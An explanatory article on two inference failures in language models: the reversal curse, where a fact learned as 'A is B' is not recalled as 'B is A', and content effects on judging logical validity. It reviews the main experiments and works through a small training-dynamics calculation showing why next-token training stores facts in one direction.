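# The reversal curse and content effects: failures of basic inference in capable language models

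## Valid inference, stored facts and the two failures

The reversal curse and content effects are two ways language models fail at elementary inference. The reversal curse occurs when a model trained on a fact in one order ("A is B") fails to produce it in the other order ("B is A"). A content effect is a change in accuracy that occurs when a logical problem's subject matter changes but its logical form stays the same. Psychologists had documented content effects in people for decades before researchers looked for them in language models. The reversal curse was named in 2023.

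The usual example of the reversal curse is a pair of questions about the actor Tom Cruise. OpenAI's GPT-4 correctly named his mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but when asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is, it failed to name Tom Cruise. The example comes from *The Reversal Curse* by Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), which named the effect.

*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) introduces content effects with the argument that all students read, some people who read write essays, and therefore some students write essays. The conclusion is true and many people accept the argument, but it is invalid because the premises allow that none of the readers who write essays are students. If "are professors" replaces "write essays", the argument keeps the same form, but people are much less willing to call it valid. Language models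 show a similar tendency.

The logical rules that settle both problems can be stated in a line or two. A system that applied those rules everywhere would make neither mistake, yet models that make these mistakes can do many other things. The two failures therefore bear on whether a highly capable system needs general rules of inference at all.

### How a model comes to hold a fact

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most current models are autoregressive, meaning that they learn to predict each token of a text from the tokens before it. At every position in a training text, the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters (also called its weights, the numbers that determine its output) to make the actual next token a little more probable. The model acquires its grammar and its store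 of facts through repeated adjustments over a vast body of text.

Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, compare autoregressive models with a type that fills in blanked-out tokens from the text on both sides. They write the autoregressive probability of a text as a product, with one factor for each token given everything to its left:

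p(x₁ x₂ … xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of a token given the tokens before it. The sentence "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" therefore trains the model to produce "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" after "Tom Cruise's mother is". To name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, the model must produce "Tom Cruise" after text that contains her name. This depends on a different conditional probability, which the sentence does not directly train.

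Developers first train a model on a very large and mixed collection of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, often to make the model follow instructions or to adapt it to one subject. Outsiders seldom know exactly what text a commercial model was first trained on, so they can't tell whether that text stated a given fact in one order or in both. Researchers can avoid this problem by fine-tuning a model on invented facts, because they decide which order the examples use. Berglund and colleagues, for example, made up a composer, Uriah Hawthorne, and a work of his called *Abyssal Melodies*.

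A fact learned in either kind of training is in the weights. It exists there only as a disposition to produce certain tokens after certain others, not as a written sentence such as "Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*". A fact is in context when it appears in the text the model is currently processing, for instance because the user has pasted it into the question. The model can then work from the words themselves without recalling anything.

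The reversal curse concerns only facts stored in the weights. Berglund and colleagues point out that a model with "A is B" in its context can easily infer "B is A", so the curse doesn't show that the model can't make the inference at all. Jeon and colleagues make the same distinction and add that it matters in practice because the prompt may not restate the relevant fact. If a user asks about Mary Lee Pfeiffer without mentioning Tom Cruise, his name has to come from the weights.

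A model's output may not show what it has inferred from its training, because models learn to predict what people would write, which is not always what is true. Berglund and colleagues concede that a model could in principle have worked out "B is A" and still not output it. An experimenter can observe only whether the reversed fact becomes more probable in the model's output.

### Rules, validity and plausibility

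An inference rule permits a step from premises of one form to a conclusion of another, whatever their subject. The best known is modus ponens, which permits the step from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* gives an example: if the university charges high fees, only the rich will enrol; it does charge high fees; therefore only the rich will enrol. Modus tollens permits the step from "if P then Q" and "not Q" to "not P". In the same example, if students who are not rich do enrol, then the university does not charge high fees.

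Two invalid patterns look much like these. The fact that only the rich enrol does not imply that fees are high, since the university might be keeping poorer applicants out by some other means. Similarly, low fees do not imply that poorer students enrol. The first mistake confuses "if P then Q" with its converse, "if Q then P", and the second confuses it with "if not P then not Q". "If P then Q" does imply its contrapositive, "if not Q then not P", which is what modus tollens relies on.

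A syllogism is an argument that draws a conclusion from two premises, typically with words such as "all", "some" and "no". For example, all humans are mortal and Socrates is a human, so Socrates is mortal. In the strict sense, a syllogism's conclusion must follow from its premises, but psychologists also use the word for invalid arguments of the same form, including the one about students and essays.

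An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, whatever the subject matter. A valid argument can have false premises. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives this example: all toasters are made of gold, and everything made of gold is a time-travel device, so all toasters are time-travel devices. The argument is valid because the premises cannot both be true while the conclusion is false. It is not sound, because a sound argument must also have true premises, as the syllogism about Socrates does.

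Most logicians hold that validity depends only on logical form. We find an argument's form by replacing the words for particular things and properties with letters and keeping words such as "all", "some" and "not". The argument about students then has the form "all A are B; some B are C; therefore some A are C". One argument with plainly true premises and a plainly false conclusion is enough to show that its form is invalid. For example, all cats are animals and some animals are dogs, but no cats are dogs. The argument about students has the same form, so it is also invalid, even though some students do write essays.

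A statement is plausible if it agrees with what is known or believed about the world. Plausibility does not affect validity. The logician Alfred Tarski wrote in 1936 that because form determines whether a conclusion follows, "this relation cannot be influenced in any way by empirical knowledge" of the things under discussion (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence*). An argument can therefore be valid or invalid whether or not its conclusion is plausible. Except for the argument about Socrates, the examples here follow the encyclopedia.

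| Argument | Valid? | Plausible conclusion? |
|---|---|---|
| All humans are mortal. Socrates is a human. So Socrates is mortal. | Yes | Yes |
| All toasters are made of gold. Everything made of gold is a time-travel device. So all toasters are time-travel devices. | Yes | No |
| All popes live in the Vatican. John Paul II lives in the Vatican. So John Paul II is a pope. | No | Yes |
| All basketballs are round. The Earth is round. So the Earth is a basketball. | No | No |

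The pope and basketball arguments have the same flawed form. Most readers see the flaw at once in the basketball argument but need a moment to see it in the pope argument, which fails because the Vatican has residents who are not popes. Someone who judged validity only by whether the conclusion was plausible would be right about Socrates and the basketball, and wrong about the toasters and the pope. A test of reasoning therefore has to include cases in which an argument's validity doesn't match the plausibility of its conclusion. Otherwise, someone who looked only at the conclusions would get the same score as someone who followed the arguments.

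People deciding what to believe are often right to consider whether an argument's conclusion is plausible. If a valid argument has an absurd conclusion, then by modus tollens at least one of its premises is false. Knowledge of the world is irrelevant only when the question is whether the conclusion follows from the premises.

### When a reversal is valid

"B is A" follows from "A is B" when "is" expresses identity, as in "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space". Only one person fits that description, so the sentence means that Tereshkova and the first woman in space are the same person. Identity is symmetric, meaning that if x = y, then y = x. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relative Identity* derives this symmetry from two more basic principles, that everything is identical to itself and that identical things share all their properties (Leibniz's Law). By the first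 principle, x has the property of being identical to x. If x = y, then by Leibniz's Law y has that property too, so y = x.

But "is" often has other meanings. In a passage quoted in *Frege's Two Senses of "Is"*, the philosopher Gottlob Frege contrasted "the morning star is Venus" with "the morning star is a planet". In the first, "is" works like an equals sign between two names for one object. In the second, it places an object under a concept that also covers many other objects. "All dogs are mammals" differs from both because it places one class inside another. Reversed, it becomes "All mammals are dogs", which is false. The strongest valid conclusion in that direction is that some mammals are dogs, provided that there are any dogs.

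Most facts worth storing relate two different things. We can write such a fact as ARB, where R is the relation that A has to B. The inverse relation, R⁻¹, which philosophers usually call the converse, holds from B to A exactly when R holds from A to B, so ARB always implies B R⁻¹ A. Whether ARB also implies BRA, with the names swapped and the relation unchanged, depends on R, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relations* (2016) distinguishes the cases. Marriage is symmetric, so swapping the names preserves truth. Love is non-symmetric, so if Ann loves Bob, Bob is loved by Ann but may or may not love her. "Taller than" is asymmetric, so swapping the names always turns a truth into a falsehood, and the correct reversal uses "shorter than".

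The mother and son example needs slightly more than this. From "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" it follows that Tom Cruise is a child of Mary Lee Pfeiffer. Concluding that he is her son also requires knowing that he is male. Even the inference to "child" relies on the meaning of "mother", so it isn't valid by form alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats inferences about kinship as "material" for this reason, giving the example that your mother's brother's son is your cousin. Adding the premise that if y is x's mother then x is y's child makes the inference to "child" valid by modus ponens.

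A reversed question may also have more correct answers than the original. A person has one biological mother, but a mother may have several children. If a model is asked to name a child of a celebrity's mother and names the celebrity's sister, a fair test has to count the answer as correct.

"A is B" is therefore shorthand for a fact with a valid inverse, as Jeon and colleagues explain. They note that where no valid inverse exists, swapping A and B may instead test for "inappropriate over-reversal". A model that learns that all dogs are mammals is correct not to conclude that all mammals are dogs. Berglund and colleagues list the pair "X implies Y" and "Not X implies not Y" among the other relations on which future work might test reversal, but this inference is invalid and is the second of the two fallacies about university fees. The valid counterpart would be "Not Y implies not X". Their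 spatial example is valid: if the cup is on the table, the table is under the cup.

Patterns in text, as well as logic, give reason to expect a model to reverse what it learns. Writers vary the order in which they state things, so a text that contains "A is B" is more likely than chance to also contain "B is A". Berglund and colleagues argue that a good learner would pick up this regularity and, after training on one order, raise the probability of the other. It could do so without understanding symmetry or inverse relations, so reversing facts would not by itself show that a model was following a rule of inference.

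### Extending knowledge and setting it aside

The reversal curse is a failure to extend stored knowledge. The model has a fact in its weights and can produce it in the trained order, but it can't answer a question that starts from the other end. A content effect is a failure to set stored knowledge aside when judging an argument's logical form. The prompt contains everything the problem requires, but the model's beliefs about students, toasters or popes still influence its judgement. A remedy for one failure may not help with the other. Putting the fact into the prompt avoids the reversal curse, but the premises of a syllogism are already in the prompt.

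A content effect can raise a score as well as lower it. As Lampinen and colleagues define the term, it covers cases where content helps by supporting the correct inference and cases where content hurts by conflicting with it. The most important form for syllogisms is belief bias, in which a reasoner accepts believable conclusions as valid and rejects unbelievable ones. A model with a strong belief bias would do well on the syllogism about Socrates just because its conclusion is believable.

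Both failures can affect the same inference. Lampinen and colleagues illustrate abstract reasoning with the step from "X is bigger than Y" to "Y is smaller than X", an ordinary use of an inverse relation that holds for any X and Y. If a model has learned in training that one invented planet is bigger than another, it may be unable to name the larger planet when the question starts from the smaller one, which would be the reversal curse. If the prompt instead tells the model to assume that puddles are bigger than seas, the model has no fact to recall, and the correct conclusion is that seas are smaller than puddles. The model shows a content effect if it answers that seas are bigger because they are in reality.

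## Experiments that show the reversal curse

Berglund and colleagues ran three experiments. Two used invented facts, so the researchers controlled the direction in which the training data stated them. The other used real celebrities and produced the Tom Cruise example, but it is weaker evidence because the researchers did not know what was in GPT-4's training data.

### Invented people

Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 make up ninety people, each with a name and a unique description, and randomly divided them into three groups of thirty. For one group, every training sentence put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*". For another, every sentence put the description first, as in "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne". Facts about the remaining thirty people appeared in both orders, in separate documents. The researchers included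 this last group only so that the model they were training could learn that such facts can appear in either order, and never tested it on those people.

Each fact appeared in thirty wordings that kept the same order, because earlier work had found that paraphrases help a model to use what it learns. That made 900 one-sentence documents for each of the two groups under test. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, on the whole collection and then asked about each person with ten prompts that had not appeared in training. An answer scored only if it matched the expected name or description exactly. The largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, gave these results:

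| Order of the training sentences | Questions in the trained order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is partly due to the scoring, since reproducing a whole description word for word is harder than reproducing a name. The reverse scores are as low as possible. A model that answered every question about a description by picking one of the thirty names at random would have scored about 3%.

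Exact matching is a blunt measure, though. Training might have made the right name a thousand times more probable and still left it too improbable for the model to output. Berglund and colleagues therefore also looked at the probabilities themselves. They gave the model a description from the name-first group and compared two quantities:

log P(correct name | description) and log P(random name | description)

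The random name belonged to someone else in the fine-tuning data. If training on "Daphne Barrington is the director" had taught the model anything about the reverse direction, the correct name should on average have been more probable than the random one. The researchers fine-tuned each of four sizes of GPT-3 three times and averaged the results over the thirty people and ten prompts in each run. Log-probabilities closer to zero mean a more probable name. If the logarithms are natural, −10.5 is a probability of about 1 in 36,000.

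| Parameters | Correct name (three runs) | Random name (three runs) | Lowest p-value (t-test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | −10.69, −10.71, −11.12 | −10.54, −10.28, −10.15 | 0.15 |
| 1.3 billion | −10.31, −9.93, −11.43 | −9.32, −9.65, −10.98 | 0.11 |
| 6.7 billion | −10.41, −10.56, −10.20 | −9.61, −10.00, −9.26 | 0.07 |
| 175 billion | −10.47, −19.49, −10.87 | −10.28, −18.79, −11.15 | 0.62 |

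None of the twelve differences is statistically significant at the 5% level, and a second test comparing the whole distributions showed no significant difference either. With only thirty people per run, a slight gain could have gone undetected, but in eleven of the twelve runs the random name was slightly more probable than the correct one. The largest model did no better than the smallest, although it has 500 times as many parameters.

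Berglund and colleagues tried several ways to help the models, including the thirty people described in both orders and the paraphrases. They also varied the learning rate (how far the weights move at each step) and the batch size (how many examples each step uses) on the smallest GPT-3 and a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta's Llama-1 family. They enlarged the data to 100 facts per group with 100 wordings each, about 40,000 documents in all. The smallest GPT-3 then scored 99.9% on description-first facts in the trained order and 0.0% in reverse. Finally, they tried prompt tuning, which leaves the weights unchanged and trains a short run of input vectors placed in front of the text. The model learned its one fact in the trained order, but in reverse, the right description made the name no easier to predict than a wrong description did.

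The control condition tested GPT-3 without fine-tuning it on the invented people. Each prompt gave three worked examples, then a sentence such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*" and a question in the opposite order. All four model sizes scored 100% in both directions, except that the smallest scored 96.67% in one of them. The task is easy because the model can copy the answer from the prompt, but the scores rule out the possibility that the models misunderstood the questions or the format.

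In another experiment, Berglund and colleagues replaced descriptions with instructions. They fine-tuned Llama-1 models on either "Answer *question* with *answer*" or "Answer with *answer* when you see *question*", where a typical question was "What was your favorite book as a child?" and the answer was *Charlotte's Web*. Each dataset had 1,100 such pairs. For 1,000 of them, the data also included the question followed by its answer, so that the model could learn to follow the instructions. They then tested whether the model would answer the other 100 questions as instructed. Models did so more than 80% of the time when the instructions put the question first, but when the answer came first, accuracy stayed below 7% and fluctuated throughout training. Some of those few correct answers were probably luck, because a model can sometimes be right by giving a related answer that it learned for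 a different question. The instructions contain no "A is B" sentences, so the failure does not depend on that wording.

### Real celebrities

In the experiment with real people, Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb. GPT-4 named a parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. For each pair, they then asked GPT-4 to name a child of the parent, and it succeeded 33% of the time.

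The researchers were generous in scoring questions that asked for a parent's child. Because GPT-4 might name a less famous sibling, they asked each question ten times and counted a success if it named the celebrity at least once. One of their graph captions gives 28% for GPT-4, which may be an average over single answers.

The 79% and 33% figures are hard to compare directly because the 33% covers only pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent. On those pairs, its score from child to parent was 100% by construction. This selection also favours the child-to-parent direction, since it excludes any pair for which GPT-4 could name the child from the parent but not the parent from the child. A fairer design would have taken the family facts from an outside source.

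Real facts also appear more often in one order than the other. People usually write about Tom Cruise and mention his mother in passing, and seldom the reverse. Berglund and colleagues acknowledge this imbalance and suggest it as the likely cause of the gap. The imbalance doesn't by itself explain the gap away, because a model that carried every fact over to the opposite order could learn the fact from a sentence written in either order. But it does leave room for another explanation, which is that "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" is a rare name, and a model may recognise rare names poorly and so recall little from them, whatever order it learned the fact in. Invented people avoid this problem because all their names are equally new to the model.

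GPT-4 may also have withheld some names because OpenAI had trained it to avoid revealing information about private individuals, and the mother of a film star is arguably one. To check this, Berglund and colleagues tested Llama-1 models that had received no such training, and all of them were much better at naming the parent than the child. The prompt also told GPT-4 to reply "I don't know" when it had no answer, and one of the prompt's three examples gave that reply. The researchers say that slightly different wording could raise the score, so the 33% is best read as a figure for one model with one prompt. This objection applies less to the results for invented people, because they rest on ten prompts per fact and on a comparison of probabilities that does not require the model to produce an answer.

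### Facts learned from scratch

The experiments with invented people are limited because fine-tuning adds only a few thousand sentences to an already trained model, and a model might absorb facts differently in its original training. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested this within days of the first result. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave the person's name first, followed by their birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and employer's city.

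Allen-Zhu and Li then trained the models to answer questions in the opposite direction, such as which person was born on October 2, 1996 in Princeton. They used 50,000 people, half of the total, for this training and tested on the other half. This gave the models far more examples of reversal than the thirty facts that Berglund and colleagues had supplied in both orders. Accuracy on the other half was still near zero, even when the question listed every attribute and asked only for a first name.

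The models had learned the facts about each person. When the training data held five biographies per person, with different wording and shuffled sentences, models answered more than 96% of questions that went from the name to an attribute, but reverse accuracy stayed near zero. It was still near zero when Allen-Zhu and Li used other model designs, fifty times as much data and models 5.5 times as large. It rose only when they rewrote the biographies so that some attributes came before the name, and then, as they point out, the question no longer reversed the order of the training text. They conclude that generative language models "cannot perform inverse knowledge search, period". The evidence supports this for models that learn by predicting text from left to right, though the rewritten biographies show that changing the training text is enough to avoid the problem.

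Allen-Zhu and Li also tested GPT-4 on Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice*. Given a sentence from the novel, it produced the next one 65.9% of the time and the preceding one 0.8% of the time. Most human readers would also find it harder to produce the preceding sentence. Allen-Zhu and Li present the result only as an illustration because they could not see GPT-4's training data.

In Allen-Zhu and Li's test with the Bible, GPT-4 could often name the verse before a given verse, but it did this by forward recall. It recalled the given verse's number, subtracted one, and recalled the verse with that number. Bible texts print the numbers both before and after the verses, so the training text contained both verse-to-number and number-to-verse order. A correct answer to a backward question may come from forward recall like this, or from a page that happened to state the fact backwards. Allen-Zhu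 and Li therefore put little weight on correct answers from web-trained models.

Influence functions provide some evidence about ordinary large-scale training. They estimate how much a particular training text affects a model's probability of producing a certain output. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) applied them to models of up to 52 billion parameters. One test sentence said that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff. Training texts that mentioned the office before the name had a consistently high influence on whether the model completed the sentence correctly, while texts with the reverse order had much less.

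The flipped texts still had some influence, which did not change when Grosse and colleagues deleted the phrase about the presidency. The texts therefore helped only by making the words "Zorald Pfaff" more familiar, without linking the name to the office. The same pattern held across model sizes and in translation, where texts with the English and the Mandarin in the opposite order had less influence. As Berglund and colleagues point out, the method relies on a series of approximations, and the models were private, so others cannot easily repeat the work. The method is still useful because it reaches the same conclusion without fine-tuning.

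### Whether the model is right to be cautious

In September 2023, a commenter signing as John from Cincinnati argued, under a post about the paper on the linguistics blog Language Log, that the failure could be proper caution. "Socrates is a man" can't be reversed, he wrote, so a model that has read many similar sentences has good reason not to swap the two sides of an "is". Another commenter, J.W. Brewer, questioned an example in an early version of the paper, which called Olaf Scholz the ninth Chancellor of Germany. That is true only if the count starts with the present Federal Republic, because the ninth chancellor since 1871 was Friedrich Ebert.

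Thomas Shaw replied in the same discussion that the invented facts have no such ambiguity. "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*" refers to one person, as does the question about who the composer is. Dennis Paul Himes added that English articles usually suggest whether a phrase expresses identity, as in "the composer", or membership of a class, as in "a man".

Two experimental results show, more convincingly than the grammar does, that the ambiguity of "is" doesn't explain the failure. GPT-3 reversed sentences of the same form almost perfectly when they were in its prompt, so it did not treat that kind of "is" as irreversible there. Uncertainty about whether "the director of *A Journey Through Time*" applies to one person or several also wouldn't produce the probabilities that Berglund and colleagues measured. A model with that uncertainty should still assign Daphne Barrington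 a higher probability than a name it had never seen linked to the film, but the fine-tuned models showed no such preference.

### When the answer is among the options

In the experiments so far, the model had to produce the missing name or description. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, used the same invented people but added multiple-choice questions with four possible answers. They fine-tuned six chat models from the Llama, Vicuna and Mistral families, with between 7 and 13 billion parameters. They scored open questions by the share of the expected words that appeared in the reply, so partly correct replies received partial credit. Random guessing on the multiple-choice questions would score 25%. The table shows the range across the six models.

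| Training order | Question asks for | Open question | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Description (trained order) | 91.5–97.4% | 65.3–74.7% |
| Name first | Name (reverse order) | 0.3–3.9% | 64.8–78.3% |
| Description first | Name (trained order) | 84.6–94.2% | 22.3–31.4% |
| Description first | Description (reverse order) | 4.9–11.1% | 24.2–28.2% |

The models show the reversal curse on the open questions. When given answer options, however, models trained on name-first facts picked the right name for a description about as often as the right description for a name. Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that the models understand that the name and the description belong to the same person, but cannot recall one from the other in the reverse direction.

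For description-first facts, these models could answer an open question about who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, but they did no better than chance when choosing the name from four options. Two larger Llama models, with 70 billion parameters, did the same. One of them, Llama 3, scored 95.8% on the open question and 26.7% with options.

To find out why, Lin and colleagues asked four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing. The fact they wrote nearly always began with a name. This happened in 70% to 97% of cases even when the question gave a description and the names appeared only among the options. One model had learned from a description-first sentence that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. Asked to match the description with a name, it wrote that Xavier Pendleton was the composer, and chose him. It had started from one of the names in the options, and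 it could not recall anything true from a name that had always come last in its training text.

The chat models had this habit before the fine-tuning. When Lin and colleagues gave the original models similar questions about real people such as J.K. Rowling, more than 90% of the recalled facts began with a name. Measurements inside two Llama models also showed that names had more effect than descriptions on the chosen option in the middle and later layers.

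This habit also explains how a model can pass the reversed multiple-choice test without reversing anything. Given a description and four names, it can start from each name, recall what it learned about that person, and choose the name whose description fits. It doesn't need to produce a name from the description, which is the step the reversal curse prevents. Lin and colleagues consider a simpler explanation, that the model picks the name that appeared most often near the description in training. Their own data count against it, because the name and the description appeared together just as often in the description-first sentences, where the models guessed at random.

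The effect was hard to remove by training. Lin and colleagues increased training on the description-first facts from 3 passes through the data to 20, but accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed near chance. They then added multiple-choice questions and their answers to the training data, covering another set of invented people. The models improved on new questions about those people but hardly at all on questions about the original people.

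Test results therefore depend heavily on the format of the question. A multiple-choice test can hide the reversal curse if the training text put names before descriptions. If the text put descriptions first, the test can make a model seem to lack facts that it can state in open-ended answers.

### Order or meaning

A model might also fail to reverse a fact because it hasn't learned that one relation is the inverse of another, as "child of" is of "parent of". This could explain the results of the celebrity experiment, where one question asked for a parent and the other for a child. It is a weak explanation for the results with invented people, because the question about the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* uses the same relation as the training sentence.

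Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, separated the two explanations directly. They trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on text about invented people linked by relations with an inverse (father and son, husband and wife, uncle and niece) or by symmetric ones (friend, brother, spouse). For most of these people, the text stated each relation from both sides, so a model could learn, for example, that "son" is the inverse of "father". For 500 small test groups, the text gave only one side, so it might state that A is the father of B but never that B is the son of A.

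Zhu and colleagues could ask two kinds of question about that one sentence. "Who is the son of A?" requires the inverse relation but keeps A before B, as in training. "Who is the father of B?" uses the trained relation but requires the model to go from B to A. Under suitable training conditions, the models correctly answered more than 95% of the questions about the inverse relation in the trained order, while their accuracy on questions in the reverse order was far lower. If ignorance of the inverse caused the reversal curse, the first kind of question should have been harder. Symmetric relations showed the same gap, which ignorance of an inverse cannot explain because these relations have no separate inverse to learn (if A is a friend of B, then B is a friend of A).

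The models could answer in either direction when the training text stated a fact in both orders. Zhu and colleagues also gave every person a job, using both sentences such as "A works as a chef" and sentences such as "chef is the job of A". Accuracy on jobs was almost the same in both directions.

The high score on inverse relations is weaker evidence of understanding than it seems. A model that had only learned to produce B after A would name B as the son of A without knowing what "son" means, and there are signs that this happened. When the training text covered 2,000 groups of people, the models scored above 95% on those questions. But they scored close to 0% when Zhu and colleagues put a new fact about unfamiliar people in the prompt and asked for its inverse. The models succeeded with unfamiliar people only after training on more examples, and the improvement was sudden. Models that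 had seen enough examples correctly completed more than 95% of sentences such as "A is the father of B. B is the son of ...". As the researchers acknowledge, even these models might find the answer by shallow matching of the few names in the prompt.

The study does not prove that these models understood inverse relations in any deep sense, but its conclusion about the reversal curse doesn't depend on that, because the reversed question repeated the relation that the model had read, and the model still failed. It is uncertain how far this result carries over to larger systems. The models had around a dozen layers, the text came from a handful of sentence templates, and Zhu and colleagues did not measure the gap between the two orders in a model trained on ordinary text.

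### Testing newer models

The largest models in these experiments date from 2020 to 2024. Allen-Zhu and Li reported in May 2024 that GPT-4 and Llama 3 still failed on examples of backward recall. None of the experiments tested a commercial model released in 2025 or 2026, so they don't show how often today's leading systems fail in this way. They do give reason to expect the effect in any model that learns by left-to-right prediction and was trained on a fact in only one order. The effect will often go unnoticed for well-known facts, because a very large body of text is likely to include them in both orders. It should be noticeable mainly for people and things that few texts mention.

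Asking a current model who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is would show very little about the reversal curse. Berglund and colleagues stated in their paper that her son is Tom Cruise, and blogs and forums copied the example, so any model whose training data includes web pages from after September 2023 has probably been trained on the fact in that order. If so, a correct answer may just be recall of that statement, and a wrong answer means the model failed to recall a fact given in the same order as the question, which is a different failure from the reversal curse.

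Newer models may also have seen the facts about the invented people in both orders. The paper states in both orders that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*, and the researchers published their data and code. A fair test of a newer model needs unpublished facts and enough access to fine-tune the model on them in one order. The test questions must then leave the facts out of the prompt and offer no list of answers to choose from.

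## Why next-token training stores a fact in one direction

Berglund and colleagues only sketch the cause. When a model trains on "A is B", the training update may add information about B to the model's representation of A. It could sensibly also add information about A to the representation of B, but they call the update "myopic" because it depends only on how well the model predicts B from A, not on any later need to predict A from B.

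### One training step by hand

Suppose a model reads one token and predicts the next. Each token x has an input vector eₓ, which the model uses when it reads x, and each token j has an output vector uⱼ, which it uses when j is a candidate answer. A matrix W connects the two. The score of token j after token x, and the probability that follows from it, are

s(j | x) = uⱼ · W eₓ

P(j | x) = exp s(j | x) / Σₖ exp s(k | x)

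Training on "A then B" means reducing the loss, −log P(B | A). One step of gradient descent moves W in the direction that reduces this loss fastest. If η is the step size and pₖ is the probability of token k after A before the step, the change is

ΔW = η (u_B − Σₖ pₖ uₖ) e_Aᵀ

The bracket raises the score of B at the expense of the other tokens. The factor e_Aᵀ determines which inputs the change affects. For the reverse question, we apply ΔW to the input B and look at the score of A:

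Δs(A | B) = η (e_A · e_B) × u_A · (u_B − Σₖ pₖ uₖ)

If e_A and e_B are orthogonal (at right angles), then e_A · e_B = 0 and the score of A after B does not change. Random vectors with many dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so two unrelated tokens are normally close to this case.

Suppose four tokens, A to D, have orthogonal vectors of length 1, W starts at 0, and η = 1. Every probability then starts at 0.25. One step on "A then B" raises the score of B after A to 0.75 and lowers the other three scores after A to −0.25. The new P(B | A) is exp(0.75) / (exp(0.75) + 3 exp(−0.25)), or about 0.475.

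| Input | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | P(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.175 | 0.475 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Further training steps push P(B | A) towards 1 and leave P(A | B) at exactly 0.25. Training on C and D in both orders would not raise P(A | B) either, because it changes only the model's predictions after C and after D.

Some overlap between the input vectors doesn't help either. If e_A · e_B were 0.2, the same step would lower P(A | B) to about 0.237, because training the model to predict B from A also makes it more likely to predict B from inputs that resemble A, including B itself.

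### What Zhu, Huang and colleagues prove

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, follow a similar model through a whole course of training. Each token has one fixed random vector, and a matrix scores each possible next token, as above. The training data contain every pair in both orders except one, which appears in a single order, so the model has plenty of evidence that pairs reverse. They prove that, with high probability,

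reverse loss now / reverse loss at the start ≥ (training loss now / training loss at the start)^ε

where ε can be as small as one likes if the vectors have enough dimensions. With ε = 0.01, training that cuts the training loss to a thousandth of its starting value leaves the reverse loss at 93% or more of where it began. The theorem also covers a model that starts from earlier training, as long as the new pairs begin close to chance.

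For ten pairs and a vocabulary of 100 tokens, the formula in the proof requires well over a hundred trillion dimensions, while real models use thousands. Zhu, Huang and colleagues report experiments in which the number only needed to grow with the logarithm of the vocabulary size, but the proof does not establish this.

Their other theorem concerns a one-layer transformer. Transformers, the networks behind nearly all current language models, use a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier tokens. The model in the theorem reads three-token sentences, "A → B" or "B ← A", in which the arrows stand for a relation and its inverse. When training starts from zero weights, the probability the model assigns to the right ending approaches 1 on the sentences it trains on. On the untrained reversals, that probability never exceeds 1/M, where M is the vocabulary size, which is no better than a random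 guess.

The theorem assumes a simplified transformer in which the arrow, the token for the relation, attends to earlier tokens but not to itself. The only earlier token is the entity, so the arrow has no influence on the answer. A model whose answer doesn't depend on the relation can't apply a rule about inverse relations, whatever its training data. The theorem therefore doesn't establish what a fuller transformer could learn.

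In their experiments, Zhu, Huang and colleagues used fuller transformers, training GPT-2-style models with 24 layers on 140 pairs in both orders and 60 pairs in one order. Over ten runs, the models learned the training sentences almost perfectly but did no better than a uniform guess on the 60 reversals. When the researchers fed in single entities, the scores were large for every trained direction and near zero for the untrained ones. The learned token vectors were also nearly orthogonal, as assumed in the hand calculation. When a sentence contained both the fact and its reversal, so that the fact was in context, the models completed new reversals without trouble.

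The same reasoning applies to chains of facts. Training on "A implies B" and "B implies C" in separate sentences strengthens the links from A to B and from B to C, but not the link from A to C. Zhu, Huang and colleagues proved this for their one-layer model and also found it in larger models. However, the model could go directly from A to C when the names of A, B and C shared a token that marked them as belonging together.

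### Facts as entries in a directed memory

A transformer's feed-forward layers process each position in the text separately. Mor Geva and colleagues have described these layers as key-value memories. Each hidden unit has a key, the input pattern that activates it, and a value, the vector it adds to the output when active. The update ΔW has the same form, with e_A as its key and the bracketed term that favours B as its value. Presenting A retrieves B, but presenting B retrieves nothing because B doesn't match the key.

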